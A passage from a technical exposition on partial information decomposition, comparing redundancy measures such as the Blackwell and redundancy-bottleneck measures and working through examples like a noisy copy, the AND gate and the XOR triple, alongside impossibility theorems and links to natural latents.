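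If we start with Z, the redundancy is zero because neither source alone provides any information about it. Once Z is known, each source determines the other, so both provide the same bit about X_1, and the total is 1 bit. If we start with X_1 instead, the redundancy is zero because the second source provides no information about it. Once X_1 is known, the first source provides no more information about Z, so the redundancy is zero again and the total is 0 bits.

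Liardi and colleagues use this example to prove that no measure can satisfy both Williams and Beer's three axioms and the chain rule. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* reaches the same result independently. The two measures in the comparison that satisfy a chain rule violate monotonicity and can give negative values for redundancy. With any measure that satisfies the axioms, a researcher who studies one feature of a stimulus and then another can't in general add the results to get the redundancy about both.

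## A noisy copy as source and target: measures defined by a shared variable

No variable that both Alice and Bob can recover carries the 0.311 bits of redundancy about the AND gate. Some PID researchers instead start with a variable Q that every source could supply, and define redundancy as the most information that any such Q gives about the target. The amount depends on what "could supply" means.

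### Two definitions

Griffith, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness*, require Q to be a function of each source:

Red = max I(Q;Y), over all Q with H(Q|X_i) = 0 for every i

The best choice is always the component label C, because C determines every other variable that each source determines. Redundancy is therefore I(C;Y), which we can call the label measure. Changing the target Y changes the redundancy but not C.

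Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, ask for less. Q need not be a function of X_i, but someone who has seen X_i must learn nothing more about the target from Q:

Red = max I(Q;Y), over all Q with I(Q;Y|X_i) = 0 for every i

We can call this the conditional measure. Any function of X_i meets its constraint, so it is never smaller than the label measure.

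### The match with the redundancy condition

The label measure's constraint, H(Q|X_i) = 0, is the exact deterministic redundancy condition with Q in place of Λ. This holds for every target. The conditional measure's constraint becomes the exact stochastic condition when the target is X, all the observables together. Once X_i is known, only the other observables can add anything, so

I(Q;X|X_i) = I(Q; other observables | X_i)

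Neither paper mentions natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced years later. The match comes from substituting X for Y. PID researchers did link these measures to Gács–Körner common information. Griffith and colleagues built the label measure from it, and Banerjee and Griffith proved that the conditional measure also equals it when there are two sources and Y = (X_1,X_2). By the structure theorem, allowing private noise in Q doesn't raise the maximum.

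A constant meets both constraints but scores zero, so a PID measure selects it only when nothing scores higher. Wentworth and Lorell don't rank redunds by score, and rely on mediation to exclude the constant instead.

A PID measure therefore always returns a number, while the search for a natural latent can fail. But if the target is the whole data, two independent coins score zero, and so do two records of a coin toss that disagree one time in a thousand. The mediation error of a constant latent is 0 bits for the coins and 0.989 bits for the records, so it distinguishes the two cases.

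### A copy that is wrong one time in ten

Let X_1 be a fair bit, let X_2 be a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten, and let the target be X_1 itself. X_1 provides 1 bit of information about the target, X_2 provides 0.531 bits, and together they provide 1 bit.

All four combinations of the sources can occur, so C is a constant and the label measure gives no redundancy. The PID equations then give 1 bit of unique information from X_1, 0.531 bits from X_2, and

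Syn = 1 − 1 − 0.531 + 0 = −0.531 bits

The equations count 0.531 bits twice. X_1 is the target, so it contains everything that X_2 reveals about the target, yet the equations treat those bits as unique to X_2. Synergy must then be negative to bring the total back to 1 bit.

The conditional measure avoids this. If Q = X_2, then X_1 determines the target Y and X_2 determines Q, so Q adds no information about Y to either source. No other Q does better, because a variable that adds no information about Y to X_2 can't contain more information about Y than X_2 does. Redundancy is therefore 0.531 bits, X_1 has 0.469 bits of unique information, and synergy is zero.

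Even so, X_2 isn't an exact redund, because 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X_2 remain given X_1. The conditional measure doesn't count that uncertainty because it is irrelevant to this target. With Y = (X_1,X_2), the uncertainty is relevant, so Q = X_2 no longer qualifies. Both measures then give zero redundancy and −0.531 bits of synergy.

Adding detail to the target can reduce the conditional measure, here from 0.531 bits to 0. Griffith and Ho state that this never happens. Banerjee and Griffith disagree, and the noisy copy is a counterexample that proves them right. The label measure can't fall in this way, because adding detail to the target never reduces the information C provides about it.

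Kolchinsky (2019) found in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* that the conditional measure also gives some redundancy for the AND gate. The best Q is X_1 OR X_2, which is 1 if either bit is 1. If Alice's bit is 1, she already knows that Q is 1, so she learns nothing from Q. If her bit is 0, she can't work out Q, but she already knows that the output is 0. The same is true of Bob. Q gives 0.123 bits about the output, which count as redundant even though Alice and Bob each have half a bit of uncertainty about Q on average. Only the label measure guarantees a variable that both of them can recover.

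### How far negative synergy goes

When the target is the pair of sources, the label measure's synergy has a simple meaning:

Syn = H(X_1,X_2) − H(X_1) − H(X_2) + H(C) = H(C) − I(X_1;X_2) = −I(X_1;X_2|C)

The synergy is the mediation error of C with its sign reversed. It is zero exactly when C is a natural latent, and negative otherwise. For example, when the clerk copied one bit perfectly and another with occasional errors, the label left 0.955 bits of dependence unexplained, so the synergy is −0.955 bits.

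Griffith and Ho give an example in which only three pairs of bits can occur, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), each with probability ⅓. The target is the pair. X_1 is the same for (0,0) and (0,1), so Q must have the same distribution for both, or it would add information about the target to X_1. Likewise, X_2 is the same for (0,1) and (1,1). Q therefore has the same distribution for all three pairs and gives no information about the target. The mutual information between the sources is 0.252 bits, and the synergy is −0.252 bits.

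In 2015, Banerjee and Griffith used copied pairs like these to prove that the conditional measure can produce negative parts. They also presented a stronger impossibility theorem, that no measure based on common information can give a non-negative decomposition when the sources are independent. That theorem is wrong. Whatever the measure, the PID equations imply

Syn = Red + I(X_1;X_2|Y) − I(X_1;X_2)

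If the sources are independent, the last term is zero, so synergy can't be negative. Unique information can't be negative either, since Q never has more information about the target than X_i does. The argument depended on a lemma that the conditional measure is always zero for independent sources, but Kolchinsky points out that the AND gate is a counterexample. These measures can still be negative when the sources are correlated.

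Griffith and colleagues decided that negative synergy isn't a real property of information, because anyone who has both sources can still read each one separately, so combining them can't destroy anything. In their view, a measure with negative synergy is too strict and leaves out some of the overlap. Banerjee and Griffith concluded that no search for a single variable Q would produce a reasonable measure.

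### Imitating Q instead of recovering it

Kolchinsky (2022), in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, kept the search for a single variable but changed both the constraint and the equations. The intersection of several sets is the largest set contained in all of them. By analogy, Kolchinsky defined redundancy as the most information about the target that any variable Q can carry while being less informative than every source. "Less informative" can be any suitable ordering of variables, and a stricter ordering gives less redundancy. A constant always qualifies as Q, so at least one candidate always exists. Gomes and Figueiredo (2023), in *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition*, built three more measures from other orderings and proved that every ordering that meets Kolchinsky's axioms gives a measure that meets Williams and Beer's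 axioms.

Kolchinsky chooses the Blackwell order, in which Q is less informative than X_i if someone who sees only X_i could process it and add noise to produce a variable with the same joint distribution with the target as Q. The statistician David Blackwell proved that this is possible exactly when X_i is at least as useful as Q in every bet on the target.

The imitation made from X_1 and the one made from X_2 don't have to agree on any particular occasion. Because of this, and because either source is already a perfect imitation of the other, the Blackwell measure gives the AND gate its full 0.311 bits.

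The conditional measure uses a stricter comparison. Kolchinsky proves that its constraint holds exactly when someone with Q can't do better in any bet than someone with X_i, even if we look only at occasions when X_i has one particular value. For the AND gate, X_1 fails this test against X_2, because when X_2 is 1, X_1 determines the output and X_2 doesn't.

Each cell of the table gives the redundancy, followed by the synergy from the PID equations, in bits.

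| Sources | Target | Label measure | Conditional measure | Blackwell measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bit and noisy copy | X_1 | 0, −0.531 | 0.531, 0 | 0.531, 0 |
| Fair bit and noisy copy | Both sources | 0, −0.531 | 0, −0.531 | 0, −0.531 |
| Three equally likely pairs | Both sources | 0, −0.252 | 0, −0.252 | 0, −0.252 |
| Two independent bits | Output of the AND gate | 0, 0.189 | 0.123, 0.311 | 0.311, 0.5 |

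The three measures always agree when the target is the pair of sources. An imitation of Q made from one source has a distribution that depends only on that source's value. The imitations from X_1 and X_2 must both match the distribution of Q given (x_1,x_2), so the structure theorem applies. Kolchinsky proves that the Blackwell measure equals H(C) in this case. Imitating Q separately from each source makes a difference only when the target leaves out some of the data.

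*What Is Redundancy?* argues that much of the disagreement in the field comes from using "redundancy" to mean both predictive capacity and informational overlap. The sources of the AND gate have predictive capacity without informational overlap.

### Changing the equations

The Blackwell measure still gives negative synergy for the noisy copy when the target is both sources. Liardi and colleagues cite numerical tests as evidence that the measure can produce negative parts, but this example proves it. Kolchinsky replies that the fault lies in the equations, which are based on the assumption that information behaves like the size of a set, so that the union of two sources is their sum minus their intersection.

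Kolchinsky defines union information separately, as the least information about the target in any variable that is more informative than every source. Synergy is the information the sources jointly provide beyond the union information. For the noisy copy with both sources as the target, the union information is 1.469 bits. This is all the information the pair provides, so synergy is zero.

The drawback is that the parts no longer sum to the total information. Redundancy is still zero, so each source has 1 bit of unique information, and the two unique parts total 2 bits even though the pair provides only 1.469 bits. Kolchinsky accepts this and keeps two separate accounts, one based on redundancy and one on union information.

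A theorem about three or more sources supports the change. If a redundancy measure is never negative, satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms, and gives two independent sources no redundancy about a copy of themselves, then the set-theory formula can't relate it to any union information bounded by the total information. The theorem doesn't show that Kolchinsky's pair of definitions is right, and a decomposition whose parts don't sum to the whole loses much of what made PID attractive.

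### The redundancy bottleneck

Changing the equations does not remove the sensitivity to noise. When the target is both sources, the Blackwell measure drops from 1 bit to 0 as soon as copying introduces any errors, just as Gács–Körner common information does. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, relaxes the constraint to remove this jump.

Suppose someone picks a source at random, without regard to the target, and computes Q from its reading. Let S be the source picked. Q should reveal as much as possible about the target but little about which source it came from. The redundancy bottleneck at level R is

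max I(Q;Y|S), over all Q with I(Q;S|Y) ≤ R

I(Q;S|Y) is the information that Q gives about the source once the target is known. The resulting measure equals the Blackwell measure at R = 0 and changes continuously with the probabilities for any R above zero.

For the noisy copy with both sources as the target, let Q be the reading from the chosen source. Q leaks nothing when the two bits agree. They disagree one time in ten, and Q then shows which source was chosen, which is a leak of 1 bit. An average leak of 0.1 bits therefore allows a full bit of information about the target. If the copy were wrong only one time in a hundred, a leak of 0.01 bits would be enough.

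R plays the same role as the tolerance ε in the redundancy condition, but ε limits how much of the latent a single observable fails to provide, while R limits how much information Q gives about which source it came from. With two equally likely sources, this is at most 1 bit, however much information the sources fail to share.

This means that even a small R can allow a large redundancy value in large systems. Suppose the sources are two independent strings of a million fair bits, and the target is both strings together. Q is blank 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise equals the chosen string. The average leak is 0.001 bits, but Q provides 1,000 bits about the target on average. The bottleneck at R = 0.001 is therefore at least 1,000 bits, even though the strings share no information. By the sum rule, a latent over the same strings with stochastic redundancy errors of at most 0.001 bits can contain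 at most 0.002 bits about them.

The bottleneck is more useful as a curve over R ≥ 0 than as a single number. In one of Kolchinsky's examples, the target is a fair bit and four sources are copies of it with error rates of 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The last source is pure noise, so the Blackwell measure is zero. As R increases, the three informative sources at first contribute equally. The source with 20% errors stops at 0.278 bits, which is all the information it has about the target, while the two best sources continue to 0.531 bits each. A researcher can see from the curve which sources overlap most without testing every subset of them.

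The curve is also easier to compute than the Blackwell measure. The exact method for that measure checks every corner of the region of possible solutions, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Kolchinsky's algorithm for the bottleneck instead improves a trial Q step by step.

### Estimating redundancy from data

These definitions all take the joint distribution as given, but a researcher usually has only a sample. Estimates of measures that depend on which pairs are impossible can then be badly wrong. A sample of ten pairs from the noisy copy has a 35% chance of containing no errors. When it contains none, the observed table usually has two blocks, and the estimated Gács–Körner common information is close to 1 bit, although the true value is 0. If the copy were wrong one time in a thousand, even a sample of a hundred pairs would contain no errors 90%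 of the time.

Because the bottleneck is continuous, a researcher can use observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities if the variables have finitely many values and R is above zero, and the result will approach the true value as the sample grows. But the algorithm needs those frequencies as input, which is impractical for data such as images. The neural network that Kleinman and colleagues trained on pairs of pictures instead learns the shared variable directly from examples, but it doesn't give an exact value for any of these measures.

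Gaussian variables are much easier, because their variances and correlations determine all the information quantities. If the target and both sources are single Gaussian readings, someone with the more informative source can imitate the other by adding noise. The Blackwell measure is then the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. For two thermometers in the bucket of water, with the temperature as the target, each reading provides 1.161 bits, all of it redundant. Together they provide 1.585 bits, so the synergy is 0.424 bits. Neither reading has unique information, so the synergy is also the temperature's stochastic redundancy error from either reading.

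With several features, it may be impossible to simulate either source from the other. For example, one weather station might measure temperature more accurately and the other humidity, so each station's data would be better for some bets. The newest paper on this problem, *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026), applies Blackwell's comparison to Gaussian variables with many components.

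## Three bits joined by exclusive-or: when information is shared by pairs but by no single bit

With two sources, an observer can get information from either one alone or from both together. A third source adds combinations such as "from X_1 alone, or from X_2 and X_3 together". An example with three bits is enough to show the problems these combinations cause.

Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair bits, and let X_3 be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Only the triples 000, 011, 101 and 110 can occur, each with probability ¼, so the system has 2 bits of entropy. Any two of the three bits are independent of each other and together determine the third.

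### Recovery from one bit and from two

A constant is the only exact redund under strong redundancy, because all four combinations of X_1 and X_2 occur. It is a poor mediator, with an error of 1 bit, because the separate entropies of the three bits add up to 3 bits but their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

Tolerating some error doesn't help much. For any latent, the mediation error plus the largest strong redundancy error is at least I(X_2;X_3|X_1), by the inequality used for the thermometers, which is 1 bit here. The constant latent has 1 bit of mediation error and no redundancy error. The full record of all three bits has no mediation error but 1 bit of redundancy error, since knowing one of the three bits leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the record. A latent that equals the full record with probability 1/2 and is otherwise blank has half a bit of mediation error and half a bit of stochastic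 redundancy error. No latent can have both of these errors below half a bit.

Under weak redundancy, the full record of the three bits is an exact redund with 2 bits of entropy, because any two bits determine it. It is also trivially a mediator, so it is an exact natural latent. No exact mediator contains less information. If a latent left two triples possible, independence of the bits given the latent would also allow a triple that differs from one of them in a single bit, which the exclusive-or rules out. However, the full record is useless as a summary because it just lists the data.

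A latent can satisfy weak redundancy even when no single observable carries any information about it. Let s and r be independent random digits, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and suppose three clerks receive r, r + s and r + 2s, modulo 3. No clerk alone learns anything about s, but any two can work it out, a scheme cryptographers call secret sharing. If two of the clerks' digits are the sources and s is the target, any PID measure without negative parts gives 1.58 bits of synergy and no redundancy. Yet s is an exact redund in the weak sense. It fails the mediation condition, however, because fixing s raises the dependence among the three digits from 1.58 bits to 3.17 instead of removing it.

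### The redundancy lattice

Williams and Beer arranged the possible combinations of sources in a redundancy lattice. Each place in the lattice is an antichain, a list of groups of sources in which no group contains another. For example, {1}{23} is the place for information that an observer could get either from X_1 alone or from X_2 and X_3 together, but not from X_2 or X_3 alone.

One list is below another if every group in the higher list contains a group from the lower one. So if every group in the lower list reveals a piece of information, every group in the higher list does too.

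The same lists can describe latents. Λ is a redund over a list if every group in the list determines it. Strong redundancy corresponds to the list {1}{2}{3}, at the bottom of the lattice, and weak redundancy to {12}{13}{23}. The LessWrong commenter who treated the two conditions as cases of one general scheme proposed this use of the lattice, and suggested looking for latents as low on it as possible, with many groups and few observables in each.

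| Groups that must each determine the latent | Largest exact redund over the XOR triple | Its entropy | Its mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} (strong redundancy) | A constant | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| {1}{23} | X_1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| {12}{13}{23} (weak redundancy) | The full record | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| {123} | The full record | 2 bits | 0 bits |

X_1 is no better a mediator than a constant, because X_2 and X_3 determine each other once X_1 is fixed.

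The right place on the lattice depends on who needs to recover the latent. If Alice sees X_1 and X_2, Bob sees X_2 and X_3, and a third observer sees X_1 and X_3, then weak redundancy is exactly the condition they need to share a latent. If each of them sees only one bit, weak redundancy doesn't guarantee that any of them can learn anything about the latent.

### Condensation: a latent for each group

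Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation uses many latents, each attached to its own group of variables. *Condensation*, a LessWrong post about the theory, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A clerk who receives some questions must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the total text fetched small for every possible set of questions. Facts that bear on two questions go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise a clerk asked both questions would fetch them twice.

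In the probabilistic version, entropy replaces length. The score for a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of all the latents with a matching tag, each conditional on the latents that have all of its tags and more. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the observables, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set. Eisenstat proved that two people who condense the same data efficiently will get latents that nearly translate into each other, which is also what natural latents are meant to achieve.

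A latent that is natural under strong redundancy always gives a good condensation. The latent goes in a notebook with every tag, and each observable gets its own notebook for the remaining detail. The XOR triple shows that weak redundancy doesn't guarantee a good condensation. For a perfect score on the question "what is X_1?", X_1 must determine every latent that has its tag. If the same holds for X_2, a latent tagged with both is a function of each of two independent bits, so it is constant. That leaves one notebook per bit, and the clerk must fetch 3 bits to answer all three questions, although their joint entropy is 2. A single notebook with the full record reduces this total to 2 bits, but then the clerk must also fetch 2 bits to answer a question about one.

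### Three bits of information in a total of two

Now let the three bits be PID sources, and let the target Y be all three together. As with two sources, the mutual information between each group of sources and Y must equal the sum of the parts at that group's place on the lattice and at every place below it. Three sources have 18 parts but only 7 such equations, and four sources have 166 parts and 15 equations.

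In *Reconsidering unique information*, Johannes Rauh and colleagues used this example to prove that the identity axiom conflicts with non-negative parts. Each bit provides 1 bit of information about Y, and all three together provide 2. Since X_1 and X_2 determine X_3, Y is a relabelling of the pair (X_1,X_2). The two bits are independent, so by the identity axiom they have no redundancy about Y, and the same is true of every other pair.

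Write Π for the size of the part at a given place. The redundancy of X_1 and X_2 is Π({1}{2}{3}) + Π({1}{2}). If no part is negative, both must be zero, and the same argument gives zero for {1}{3} and {2}{3}. Only two of the parts that make up X_1's information about Y are left:

Π({1}) + Π({1}{23}) = 1 bit

Likewise, Π({2}) + Π({2}{13}) and Π({3}) + Π({3}{12}) are 1 bit each. These six parts are all different, so they total 3 bits. But all 18 parts must add up to 2 bits, so the remaining eight would have to total −1 bit, which contradicts the assumption that no part is negative.

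*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* shows that the proof works with weaker assumptions than Rauh and colleagues made. The identity axiom has to hold only for independent sources, and monotonicity isn't needed as a separate assumption. However, the proof also relies on an assumption they didn't state, that relabelling the target makes no difference.

Any two of the three assumptions can hold together. Williams and Beer's I_min, for instance, has no negative parts and does not depend on labels. On the XOR triple it puts 1 bit at {1}{2}{3} and 1 bit at {12}{13}{23}, which add up to the correct total. But it violates the identity axiom, and it treats the bit at {1}{2}{3} as available from each of the three bits even though any two of them are independent.

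### Which assumption to give up

According to Liardi and colleagues, Rauh later described the XOR triple as having one bit of redundant information that is not shared. The three sources provide 3 bits when counted separately but only 2 together, so one bit is redundant, even though any two of them are independent. The lattice has no natural place for this kind of redundancy.

Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to find how many of 20 proposed properties could still be compatible, given the theorems known so far. With three or more sources and Williams and Beer's axioms, 18 could be compatible if parts of the information are allowed to be negative. Requiring non-negative parts reduces this to 17 if relabelling is allowed to change the result, or 16 if the identity axiom is dropped, even for independent sources.

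The count doesn't settle which properties matter most, and the two reviews of the problem disagree. Liardi and colleagues think relaxing invariance under relabelling could be a viable solution. *Novel Inconsistency Results* treats that invariance as the assumption to give up last, since nobody should be more certain about tomorrow's weather in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. It treats the identity axiom as easier to give up, because that axiom concerns one special case and doesn't extend any basic property of mutual information. It also accepts negative parts if the measure comes with an explanation of what they mean.

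The shared-exclusions measure, which gave 0.123 bits of redundancy for the AND gate, offers such an explanation. Suppose X_1 and X_2 are the sources, X_3 alone is the target, and all three are 0. Alice sees X_1 and Bob sees X_2, so both know that at least one source is 0. This rules out only the case where both sources are 1. X_3 is 0 in only one of the three remaining cases, so the probability of the true answer falls from ½ to ⅓. The shared knowledge is misleading, and the measure gives a redundancy of log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. This reading is coherent, but it describes what Alice and Bob would believe from their shared knowledge alone, not how much information either could extract from X_1 or X_2.

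The chain rule raises a similar problem even with two sources. Applied to the target (X_1,X_3), it gave 0 bits of redundancy when X_1 came first and 1 bit when X_3 came first. *Novel Inconsistency Results* strengthens this conflict by assuming less. The only relabelling it needs is a swap of the target's two halves. Instead of requiring every part to be non-negative, it requires only that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources which each determine the target share all of it.

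Dropping the identity axiom isn't enough to keep the chain rule, because non-negative parts and the chain rule together imply that axiom. The chain rule can be kept if the decomposition is allowed to depend on the order of the target's halves. One such decomposition applies I_min to the first half of the target, and then to the second half given the first. For (X_1,X_3) it gives 1 bit of unique information from each source, and for (X_3,X_1) it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Few researchers would want an answer that depends on this order. *Novel Inconsistency Results* considers it reasonable to give up the chain rule instead, if a measure has a convincing practical meaning, as Bertschinger and colleagues' measure does in terms of bets.

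### Is the lattice itself at fault?

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, attribute the problem to the rule that the parts must add up to the whole. They assume symmetry, monotonicity, self-redundancy and the identity axiom for independent sources, along with the PID equations for one and two sources. The equation for all three sources then fails for the XOR triple, because the parts add up to 3 bits and the total is 2. Their proof also requires the remaining eight parts to be nonnegative, an assumption they don't list. Liardi and colleagues point out the same omission in a related proof by Lyu and colleagues.

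Lyu and colleagues compare the XOR triple with a larger system to rule out the possibility that the parts would give the right total under a different rule, such as one that leaves some of them out of the sum. The larger system is made of three independent XOR triples, and each source holds one bit from every triple. The target consists of the first source's bit from the first triple, the second source's bit from the second, and the third source's bit from the third.

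Each bit of this target is available from one source alone, or from the other two together. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, the parts at {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are 1 bit each and all the others are zero, as in the single triple. But the three target bits are now independent, so the total is 3 bits instead of 2, and no fixed selection of parts can add up to the right total in both systems.

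*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) extends this result from sums to formulas of any kind. It starts from the intended meaning of the lattice instead of axioms about redundancy. It builds the target from components, and any group of sources either determines a given component or gives no information about it. It places the entropy of each component on the lattice according to the smallest groups that determine it. Two systems can have the same value at all 18 places and still have different totals, so no function of those values gives the total in every case.

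This theorem depends heavily on how the components are placed. In the single triple, X_1, X_2 and X_3 are three separate components, even though any two determine the third. Listing only two would give the right total, but the definition does not allow this, and nothing about the system singles out a bit to omit.

A decomposition that obeys the PID equations has to distinguish between the two systems. I_min assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3} in both, but it assigns 1 bit to {12}{13}{23} for the single triple and 2 bits for the larger system. So consistent decompositions on the lattice can exist, but the theorem shows that they can't always place information where the lattice's own definition requires.

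Lyu and colleagues suggest no longer treating the lattice as a complete description, and also recording relations between the parts, for example in a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two items. When the target is the three sources themselves, they also propose a repair that keeps only the ten places that include a group with a single source, and uses Gács–Körner common information for what all three sources share. The parts at {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are then always equal, and the total is the sum of all ten parts minus one of those three. For the XOR triple this gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

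The repair works less well on noisy data. Each of the three equal parts is

I(X_1;X_2|X_3) − I(X_1;X_2) + the common information of all three

For three copies of a hidden fair bit, each independently wrong one time in ten, this is 0.09 − 0.32 + 0 = −0.23 bits. The noise removes the common information, so the repair is as sensitive to rare errors as the exact redundancy condition.

*Novel Inconsistency Results* argues against any change in the equations for a more basic reason. Any information X_1 carries about the target is either also available from X_2 or not, so if the redundant and unique parts don't add up to all the information X_1 carries about the target, at least one of them isn't what its name suggests.

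### Testing a variable without dividing a total

None of these results affects the redundancy condition, which concerns how much uncertainty remains about one variable at a time. In the XOR triple, X_1 is an exact redund over {1}{23}, X_2 over {2}{13} and X_3 over {3}{12}, and all three statements are true together. Each variable has 1 bit of entropy, so the entropies sum to 3 bits, but the condition does not involve adding them. The joint entropy H(X_1,X_2,X_3) is 2 bits because X_1 and X_2 determine X_3.

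The results are a reason not to treat "bits of redundancy" as a share of a total. Suppose a neuroscientist records three neurons and reports that 40% of their information about a stimulus is redundant. Readers can't safely infer that the other 60% is unique or synergistic, because if the measure allows negative parts, the positive parts can add up to more than 100%, and if it doesn't, the 40% may include information that no two of the neurons share.

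Researchers can avoid the problem by using only ordinary mutual information. They can add up the information each source gives about the target, subtract the information all the sources give together, and report the difference. For the XOR triple with all three bits as the target, this difference is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the same as the mediation error of a constant latent. It measures how much repetition exceeds synergy, without assigning the repeated bit to any particular group of sources.
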